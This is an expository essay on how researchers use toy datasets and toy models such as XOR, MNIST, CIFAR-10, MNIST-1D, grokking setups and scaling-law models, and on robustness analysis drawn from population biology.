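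Chess had simple rules, a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games and a rating system that made progress easy to measure. In 1950 Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play it. A program could search nearly every line of play to a fixed depth, or it could follow only a few promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the selective method but worked out only the exhaustive one, which uses the minimax algorithm. The program scores the final position of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. If one move allows replies worth 3 or −5 to the program and another allows replies worth 1 or 0, the program chooses the second move, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5.

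Minimax was easy to write and played better on faster computers, so it won tournaments. By the 1970s programmers had almost abandoned selective search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used minimax to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, examining 200 million positions per second. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies" if geneticists had spent the century breeding flies to race, and he complained that computer chess had developed in much the same way.

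Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little theory, and he blames minimax and the tournaments more than the game. Later work supports him. With AlphaZero, DeepMind used chess to study how a program can learn by playing against itself, so the game was still useful for a different research question.

### XOR and the perceptron

One of the smallest standard tests for neural networks has only four examples. XOR, or "exclusive or", equals 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A linear threshold unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, its weights would have to meet four conditions:

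| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four.

Two hidden units are enough to solve XOR. Let h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. An output unit that fires when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5 computes XOR, because h₁ detects at least one active input and h₂ cancels h₁ when both inputs are active.

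Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more than this in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their perceptrons could have fixed detectors that each took several inputs, and a single threshold unit combined the results. The order of a problem is the number of inputs its largest detector needs. XOR has order 2, since a detector for "both inputs are 1" solves it. Parity, the question of whether an odd number of n inputs are 1, has order n.

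The proof for parity starts from the fact that the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1. Averaging a solution over all reorderings of the inputs therefore gives a solution that depends only on this count. If no detector depends on more than k inputs, the averaged solution is a polynomial in the count, of degree at most k. It must change sign each time the count goes up by one, which makes n sign changes as the count goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n.

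These results apply to perceptrons of bounded order. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could overcome many of the limits, but they doubted that anyone could train them. Funding agencies and many AI researchers concluded more simply that neural networks were a dead end. The chapter calls this the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI, but its actual effect is harder to establish. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a forum essay, argues that early neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon anyway.

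XOR disproves the claim that a single threshold unit can compute any rule. The mistake was to extend this result to networks with hidden layers, which can solve XOR with two hidden units. Success on XOR is also easy to overrate, because it shows only that a network can combine two inputs nonlinearly.

### Why MNIST is too easy

MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed its history in *Cold Case*. The US standards institute NIST had published a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by high school students. In the 1990s Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges mixed the two groups so that the training and test digits would be alike. They prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers were slow.

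Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, calls MNIST the fruit fly of deep learning. A researcher can train a strong classifier on it in under a minute with a few dozen lines of code, and Adam, dropout and generative adversarial networks all began as MNIST experiments. But logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, reaches 94% accuracy. Fully connected and convolutional networks both exceed 99%, so MNIST can barely show whether convolution helps.

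The digits are also unusually unambiguous. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people can read essentially all of them, while many digits in an older postal collection look unrecognizable. A language model faces a very different problem, because most stretches of text have several reasonable next words.

The datasets also differ in intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe how their images vary. If images vary in d independent ways, doubling the radius around one of them should include about 2^d times as many neighbours. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used distances between neighbours to estimate d. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Each range comes from repeating the estimate with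 different numbers of neighbours.

Pope and colleagues then generated artificial dog pictures, controlling how many factors varied between them. Networks needed more training examples when more factors varied, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. The small size of MNIST's images is therefore not the main reason it is easy. Even with every dataset resized to 32 by 32 pixels, ImageNet's estimated dimension was about twice MNIST's.

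### What MNIST can still show

An easy dataset can still provide a counterexample. The forum post *Omniscaling to MNIST* describes an experiment on unlearning, which means training a model to behave as if it had never learned something. The researchers fine-tuned a trained digit classifier until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had seen only zeros and ones. They then trained both networks on the digits 2 to 9. The fine-tuned network learned these digits much more easily, so its weights still held information about them. Matching the outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The team later found essentially the same result in language models.

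The post also recommends a stricter rule, that a method isn't a good idea if it doesn't work on MNIST. It concedes that the rule is false, because language models exploit features of language that digits lack. A commenter adds that filtering ideas this way would discard many good ones, since a classifier can solve MNIST without doing anything interesting.

One of the post's examples illustrates this risk. Its author decided in 2022 not to work on reverse-engineering networks, reasoning that a small MNIST network might classify digits accurately without containing any interpretable algorithm. But language models do contain some interpretable algorithms, such as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These would be of no use in a network that processes one digit at a time.

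### A second test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Of these, 10,000 are for testing. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes how CIFAR-10's creators paid students to select the pictures from Tiny Images, a noisy collection of 80 million images from search engines. CIFAR-10 became popular because it was small enough for quick experiments but hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

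Architecture matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), a fully connected network scored 52.6% on CIFAR-10, an early convolutional design 70.9% and the deeper ResNet18 83.4%. Starting from weights trained on MNIST changed each score by less than two points and made ResNet18 slightly worse.

By 2018 researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. To check whether those scores held up on new images, Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 more from Tiny Images, following the original instructions and matching the original mix of search terms. All 30 models they tested did worse on the new images. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

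Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the comparison to more models and to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

A four-point lead for newer models on the old test set grew to nearly seven points on the new one. If their higher scores had come from repeated tuning on the old images, the lead should have shrunk.

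However, the best network's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of one of the weakest did not quite double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. A simple model that Recht and colleagues propose explains both facts. Each network has a skill s, the difficulty of the pictures has an average μ and a fixed spread scaled to 1, and accuracy is Φ(s − μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ by 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 98.4% to 95.5% and one of 85.6% to 73.0%. The measured values were 95.5% and 73.1%. These results are what we would expect if the new pictures were harder by the same amount for every network.

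Small choices in data collection can make test pictures harder to classify. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often workers had to agree that a picture showed its class. Models' average accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. The experiments can't rule out that tuning on the original test set had inflated every model's score equally.

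MNIST offers a cleaner check, because Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that its creators never distributed. The digits came from the same source as the official ones, and nobody had tuned a model on them. A convolutional network's error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and other models' error rates also rose slightly. The models again ranked in nearly the same order.

Rankings stay reliable longer than scores when a test set is reused, because researchers compare models on the same images. Suppose classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170, with 40 digits that only A gets wrong and 10 that only B gets wrong. Yadav and Bottou calculate that B's lead stays statistically significant even if it is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the uncertainty in A's error rate is half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point gap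 between A and B.

### Do results on small images carry over to large models?

The new test sets show that rankings hold when the images change, but not whether they hold for larger networks or different kinds of data, which is what most researchers need to know. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) tries its new design on CIFAR before ImageNet because the small runs take little compute, which is a good reason. It also argues that a small dataset discourages memorization, which seems backwards, since fewer examples are easier to memorize.

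The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which trained small and large versions of an image network on several training sets and measured how confidently each version classified particular test images. The large network's results were close to a linear function of the small one's, so researchers could use the small network to predict how a change in the training data would affect the large one. But both networks were trained on the same kind of data, so this supports extrapolating from small networks more than from small datasets.

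Changing the dataset has less consistent effects. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) forecasts a network's final performance from measurements made early in training. A forecasting model fitted to CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, compared with 3.8 for one fitted to Fashion-MNIST itself. Rankings transferred better, with correlations between predicted and actual rank ranging from 0.52 to 0.89 across six transfers between datasets. Even at 0.89, the forecasts can still misrank two methods that perform similarly, and all these datasets are small.

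Methods can also rank differently on small and large datasets. Greydanus used gradient descent to design an activation function for a tiny dataset, where it clearly beat standard choices such as ReLU, but it ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He also found that pooling, which merges neighbouring values inside a network, helped when training examples were scarce but not when they were plentiful, so a method's advantage on a small dataset may come from the dataset's size.

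### Redesigning the test system

Greydanus built MNIST-1D, a tiny dataset, to correct MNIST's faults. A short program starts from ten hand-drawn curves shaped like digits, then pads, shifts, scales and tilts them and adds noise. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers, compared with 784 in MNIST, and there are 4,000 training examples by default. Logistic regression scores 32%, a fully connected network 68% and a convolutional network 94%, so differences between models that are hard to see on MNIST are obvious here.

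Because a program generates the data, researchers can change one property at a time. Shuffling the 40 positions in the same way for every example lowers the convolutional network's score to 56% and leaves the other two scores unchanged, so the convolutional network's advantage must come from the order of the points.

*Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) lists several known effects that MNIST-1D reproduces, often within minutes on an ordinary processor. One is double descent, which Greydanus reproduced in a few hours of work. He noticed that the network size at which test error peaks depends on the loss function. With 4,000 examples and ten classes, his rule puts the peak near 40,000 parameters for squared error but near 4,000 for log-likelihood.

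Another is the lottery ticket effect, in which a small part of a large network trains as well as the whole. In a network with 92% of its weights removed, the advantage survived when Greydanus reversed every sequence but shrank much more when he shuffled the positions. The remaining weights also tended to be next to each other. This suggests that the pruned network had acquired some of the local structure that engineers build into convolutional networks. The study took two days and is a good example of using a toy dataset to reproduce an effect and then investigate its cause.

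Other researchers have kept CIFAR-10 and made training faster. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) also reports reaching 96% in 46.3 seconds. This speed lets researchers detect small effects by repeating runs. Suppose two recipes differ by 0.1 percentage points on average, while single runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Comparing one run of each would give the wrong winner more than a third of the time. With a hundred runs of each, the difference would be 3.5 times its standard error, and at 3.29 seconds per run, all 200 runs would take about 11 minutes.

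### What a community can overfit

Researchers know more about a shared dataset than about a new one. They know what score to expect from a working MNIST classifier, so a bad result usually points to a bug. They also know some of the dataset's oddities. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left MNIST digits half a pixel off centre on average. They also found that networks trained on properly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set, so a standard score partly measures how well a network has adapted to the error.

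Overfitting to the test images themselves has turned out to be mild. A more serious danger, as in computer chess, is that a whole community can settle on methods that suit one kind of problem. The new test sets couldn't detect this. A better CIFAR-10 classifier also does better on new CIFAR-10 pictures, just as a better chess program also wins new games, but neither result shows that the method is useful for anything else.

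AI agents are now being used to speed up training on CIFAR-10. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents cut the average time to reach 96% accuracy from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. They rejected one fast recipe because it averaged 95.956%, then adjusted its schedule and got 96.008%, a difference of about five test images in 10,000. Faster training lets other researchers run experiments with less compute, but a recipe adjusted this closely to one threshold on one dataset is weak evidence about how to train any other network.

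## If a toy model shows the same effect, does it have the same cause?

The two-weight network's loss stalls and then drops because each weight scales the other's gradient. A network with a single weight can produce exactly the same loss curve if a programmer raises its learning rate during training from about 0.00002 to 0.4. Because the curves match, we need an experiment to tell the networks apart, such as changing their initial output. If both start with an output of 0.25 instead of 0.0001, the two-weight network's loss falls immediately, while the single-weight network's loss still stalls until the learning rate rises.

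Reproducing a phenomenon in a toy model identifies one sufficient cause, but the phenomenon may have a different cause in a large network. Liu mentions the common criticism that a real model may behave like the toy one "for entirely different reasons". The problem is acute for grokking and scaling laws, because several toy models reproduce each.

### How a small Transformer adds

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small Transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles. A standard example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

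Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

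The finished network adds by turning numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it represents a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and does the same for b. It then uses trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c receives a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With one frequency, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores high at one usually scores low at another.

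Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, whereas deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

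This is strong evidence about how the finished network adds, but it doesn't explain why generalization came late. To explain the delay, Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training. The algorithm formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss hardly moved. The test loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. They concluded that weight decay drives the process, and their networks did not grok without it or another form of regularization.

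The modular addition algorithm can't explain grokking in general, because networks also grok on tasks that involve no addition. It also isn't the only way networks learn to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### Large weights or lazy training?

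Perhaps generalization is late because the initial weights are too large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured the size of a network's weights by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. They argued that solutions that generalize have norms near some value w_c, while many solutions that merely fit the training data have larger norms. A network that starts at a large norm w₀ quickly finds a solution of the second kind, and weight decay then has to bring the norm down. With a weight decay of γ, the norm shrinks exponentially, so this takes a time of about

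t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. To check this, they trained a small network to imitate another and varied the weight decay from 0.03 to 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy stayed the same, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay. They also produced grokking where it doesn't normally occur, for example on MNIST, by cutting the training set to 1,000 digits and enlarging the initial weights.

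However, enlarging the initial weights also makes training lazier, meaning that the hidden features change less. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* by multiplying the network's output by a constant α without changing the size of the initial weights. A large α makes training lazy because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. They also divided the learning rate by α² so that the output initially changed at the same rate for every α.

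Lowering α shortened the delay and finally eliminated it, both in the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok* and in Nanda and colleagues' Transformer. If the norm itself caused the delay, changing α should have made little difference. Grokking can also occur without a fall in the weight norm. Kumar and colleagues observed it in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and the norm rose throughout training.

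Their own explanation is that a lazy network first fits the training data using its initial features, which suit the task poorly, and finds better features only later. If so, the delay should also depend on how well the initial features suit the task. They tested this on random inputs by replacing the labels with patterns ranked by how hard they were for the initial features. With the easiest pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th pattern the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. This is stronger evidence for the lazy-to-rich account than the output-scale experiment, because the researchers changed neither the weights nor α.

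In this account, weight decay can still trigger or speed up the change from lazy to rich training (*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, 2025), which would explain why it shortened the delay in the earlier experiments.

### Rounding errors

Nanda and colleagues' Transformer needed regularization to grok, but Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network did not. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to the loss function, which was squared error for the two-layer network and cross-entropy for the Transformer. To compute cross-entropy, the network first gives each possible answer a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability.

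Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its predictions. Eventually the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17. Calculating the loss then involves adding e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, to 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to 1, so the gradient for the correct answer becomes exactly zero and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

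Two changes to training tested this account. First, replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly let networks grok without weight decay. Second, removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly scales up the logits, let networks generalize without a delay. According to this account, the growth of the logits causes the delay, while rounding explains why some networks never generalize.

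Replacing the exponential changes the loss function as well as the rounding. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) changed only the rounding, by rewriting the formula for the ordinary loss so that the computer never adds a tiny number to 1. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks still grokked, and they did so faster. Their final test accuracy averaged 100%, compared with 94% for the standard formula. On a harder task without weight decay, the standard formula caused test accuracy to fall from 61% to 23% when the logits reached the rounding limit. With the rewritten formula, it rose to 85%. Rounding can therefore interfere with grokking, but it doesn't cause the delay.

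The same rounding error explains why an earlier theory of grokking looked plausible. In some experiments the training loss spikes repeatedly and test accuracy jumps at each spike, so researchers suspected that the spikes caused generalization. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes. Barron and colleagues found that spikes slowed grokking in networks with weight decay, so the spikes are not a general cause of it. They also say that logit gaps this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training, which makes the mechanism less likely to matter for large language models.

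### Does grokking have a single cause?

An even simpler model groks for a different reason. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give each example a label y of +1 or −1, one informative input equal to εy, and many inputs of pure noise. The model's output is uv times the informative input plus a weighted sum of the noise inputs. The noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels. But when ε is small, the product uv grows slowly, much as ab does in the two-weight network, and takes a time of order 1/ε to become useful.

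This model groks without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' Transformer needed weight decay to grok. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 even prevented the model from reaching 95% test accuracy. Its learning curves look like those of other grokking networks, but Gning and Dohmatob warn that similar curves can come from distinct mechanisms.

Grokking doesn't require late feature learning either. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay and has no hidden features to learn.

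| Proposed cause of the delay | Does changing it affect the delay? | Does grokking occur without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm has to shrink | Yes, stronger weight decay shortens the delay | Yes, in addition modulo 23 with a rising norm |
| Features change late | Yes, a smaller output scale removes the delay | Yes, in ridge regression |
| Logits grow without limit | Yes, removing most of that growth removes the delay | Yes, with squared error, which penalizes outputs that are too large |
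| Softmax rounds a gradient to zero | Yes, but accurate arithmetic doesn't remove the delay | Yes, with the repaired formula |

No cause in the table is necessary for grokking, so nobody can infer the cause in a new network from its learning curve. The output-scale experiment is the best way to separate the effect of weight norm from that of lazy training, and the repaired loss is the best way to isolate the effect of rounding. But changing the output scale also changes the size of the logits in a network trained with cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate lazy training from logit growth in Nanda and colleagues' Transformer.

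Other interventions are harder to interpret because they change more than one thing at once. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) attributes grokking to a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal representation spreads over its available directions. During training, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example's representation while holding the weight norm constant. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average over ten runs (p = 0.044). But mixing examples also corrupts the training signal, which could slow generalization even if entropy played no role.

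### One scaling law, several toy models

Larger language models have lower loss, and the decline follows a power law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 16% lower loss.

One toy model explains this by dividing what a network learns into separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). A network with the first n skills still makes errors whenever it needs one of the others, and the total frequency of those is proportional to

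(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α/α

Since n is proportional to N, the loss falls as N^−α. The model matches Kaplan's exponent if skill frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.076.

Another toy model, from *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), has no skills. It assumes that the data lie on a curved surface with d dimensions and that the network approximates a smooth function on it. If N parameters divide the surface into about N patches, each patch has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). A flat approximation within a patch has an error proportional to the width squared, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d). This matches Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 if d is 4/0.076, or about 53.

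Both models fit because each has a free number that researchers can calculate from the exponent, so they would have fit almost any exponent. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study fitted a different formula, which first subtracts the loss that no network could avoid, and found an exponent of about 0.34. The skills model can match this with frequencies that fall as rank to the power −1.34, and the surface model can with about 12 dimensions.

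A better test is to measure the free number another way. Sharma and Kaplan did this with small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could vary the dimension, and the measured dimensions agreed with the exponents. Michaud and colleagues tested the skills model on the Pythia language models, whose loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. They sorted one model's predictions into clusters and treated each cluster as a skill. The skills model predicted that cluster sizes would fall as rank to the power −1.083, and the measured power was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the true value could easily lie anywhere from −1.04 to −1.44. That range is compatible with both Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's, so the measurement hardly tests the skills model.

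The skills model also predicts the exponent for the amount of data. If learning a skill takes a minimum number of training examples, this exponent should be α/(α + 1), which is 0.071 when α is 0.076. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. The model also implies that the loss on a particular word should drop suddenly when the network learns the relevant skill. In the Pythia models, this happens for some words, but for most the loss falls gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those words takes many skills. This may be true, but the explanation makes the model harder to refute, since any smooth curve could be a sum of enough small jumps.

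A third explanation uses the superposition network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how many features their version stored. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the remaining features occurred, much as in the skills model. When it stored nearly all of them in superposition, the loss came from interference between features. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the network's width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

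The superposition account is easier to refute because its exponent of 1 for width can't be adjusted in this way. Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open language models and reported that all of them had strong superposition and that their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. They also found that their account agrees with the Chinchilla law. If depth grows in proportion to width m, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^−1/3, which is close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34.

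This is better evidence than a fitted exponent because the researchers also measured the proposed mechanism in the language models. But wider language models usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement may come from depth, which the toy model leaves out because it has no Transformer layers. In the toy network, the researchers changed the amount of superposition and the scaling changed. The same experiment on language models of equal depth would be much more convincing than a comparison of existing models.

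Developers already use measured scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing budget, and they can do so without knowing what causes those laws. The cause was still unsettled in 2026, when Simon and colleagues listed predicting scaling laws among ten open directions for theory.

### Ideas, signatures and experiments

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that researchers move from an idea to a signature to a tailored experiment. The idea is a claim about how a system behaves or why, usually worked out in a simplified setting, and a statement of where the claim should apply. The signature is a measurable pattern that should appear in a realistic model if the idea holds there. In the experiment, researchers look for this pattern where it should be strongest. They vary one factor that should change the pattern and, as a control, another that should not.

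One of his examples is the linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel. If it describes an ordinary network, the network's predictions should stay close to the approximation's early in training, match them more closely when the network is wider, and match them less closely as its features change. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in image classifiers in 2019 and found the early match.

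A signature helps identify a cause only if rival explanations don't also predict it. Another of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Its signature is that the network's outputs change roughly linearly as one image blends into the other. But mixup trains the network to do this, so finding the pattern doesn't show why the method improves accuracy on ordinary images. He also accepts coarse patterns as signatures, such as a quantity that usually increases. That is reasonable for noisy systems, but several explanations are more likely to share a coarse prediction than a precise one.

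In grokking, for example, stronger weight decay shortens the delay before the model generalizes, but this is a poor signature because it fits the accounts based on weight norm, lazy training and logit growth. A dose-response relation is a more demanding test because it specifies how much the effect changes with the proposed cause. *Omnigrok* predicted that the delay would be inversely proportional to weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob derived a formula for when their model would reach 95% test accuracy, and it matched their simulations across different signal strengths and weight decays.

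Researchers can also check that an effect disappears when its supposed cause is removed. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual inputs for addition modulo 113, in which each number has its own input unit, with random codes of 14 binary digits. This made memorization harder, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy instead of lagging behind it. The result confirms that the delay depends on easy memorization, but it doesn't help decide between explanations of the delay, because in all of them the network fits the training data first.

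Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because the training loss then tracks the test loss. A large language model that sees most of its training text only once is close to this situation. If it suddenly acquires an ability during such training, the curve may resemble grokking, but delayed generalization from memorized examples is an unlikely cause. To argue that a late change from lazy to rich training is responsible, researchers would need to show that the relevant features stayed nearly fixed beforehand and that changing the output scale shifts when the ability appears.

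## Does agreement among several toy models add evidence?

When a single toy model produces an effect, one of its simplifications may be responsible. If several models with different simplifications all produce the effect, it seems less likely to depend on any one simplification. But the same effect can have different causes in different models, as grokking does across many toy models. Population biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much evidence such agreement adds.

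### Levins's independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, and that nobody could solve it or make sense of the answer. Biologists therefore simplify, but they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that the shared result probably doesn't depend on any one model's simplifications.

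His example of a robust result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. One of his models has two possible environments, and another has a continuous range of them. Both ignore genetics and identify only which population would be best adapted, so he added a third model that follows one gene with two variants. All three support the same general conclusion.

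Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models implied that species with a higher growth rate r have smaller average populations. But in both models, a higher r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody intended when defining r. Adding a constant rate of predation p to one of the models reverses the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 1 settles at 900.

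### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's suggestion into a procedure:

1. Find a result that a varied group of models share.
2. Find the structure in those models that produces the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a conditional claim about the world: other things being equal, a system with this structure will show this result.
4. Test how far conditions can change before the claim fails.

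He illustrates the procedure with Volterra's equations, in which killing predators and prey at the same rate favours the prey. This effect remains if the environment can support only a limited number of prey, although the endless population cycles disappear. It also remains if each predator can eat only a limited amount.

The size of the effect is less robust than its direction. In the Adriatic example, fishing lowered the average number of predators by 20%. If the environment supports at most four times the average number of prey, fishing lowers the average number of predators by a third, while the average number of prey still rises by 20%.

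The claim is that a general pesticide will increase prey and reduce predators if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. To apply it to a real fishery, a biologist must still show that the fishery has this structure and that nothing else interferes.

### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If biologists know that at least one model in a group is true, then anything all the models imply is also true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement does not show that the shared result is true. Biologists use robustness analysis in exactly those cases, when all their models are idealized.

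In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) argued that most scientific models are partly true and partly false. Each of his models combines a core C, which the biologist trusts or wants to test, with a variable part V, added for convenience. If C implies a result when combined with every admissible V, then C alone implies it. Modellers rarely try every V, so agreement across a wide range of them gives confidence rather than proof. Levins added that observation still matters in choosing the core and testing its predictions.

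Weisberg concedes more to the critics. In his view, agreement among models identifies a conditional claim but doesn't confirm it. Our confidence in the claim comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system. He also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models all share a structure, the real system very likely has it too. That inference seems doubtful for deep learning, where theorists choose models they can solve. A structure may be common in their models because it makes the equations tractable.

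McLoone, Orzack and Sober give a recent version of the objection. They argue that a derivation is a mathematical truth, which a perfect reasoner would already know, so learning it shouldn't change any probabilities. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that modellers are not perfect reasoners. When they derive a result without some assumption, they learn that the result didn't need it, and they can reasonably become more confident that the remaining assumptions matter. Lehtinen accepts that this confirms nothing empirically unless evidence also supports some of the models' parts or results, and even then he expects the gain to be small.

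### Ruling out rival explanations

Models can agree because they are nearly identical, so any defence of robustness has to explain which differences between models matter. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new model or experiment adds evidence if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones left open, even if it is almost the same as an earlier one in every other respect.

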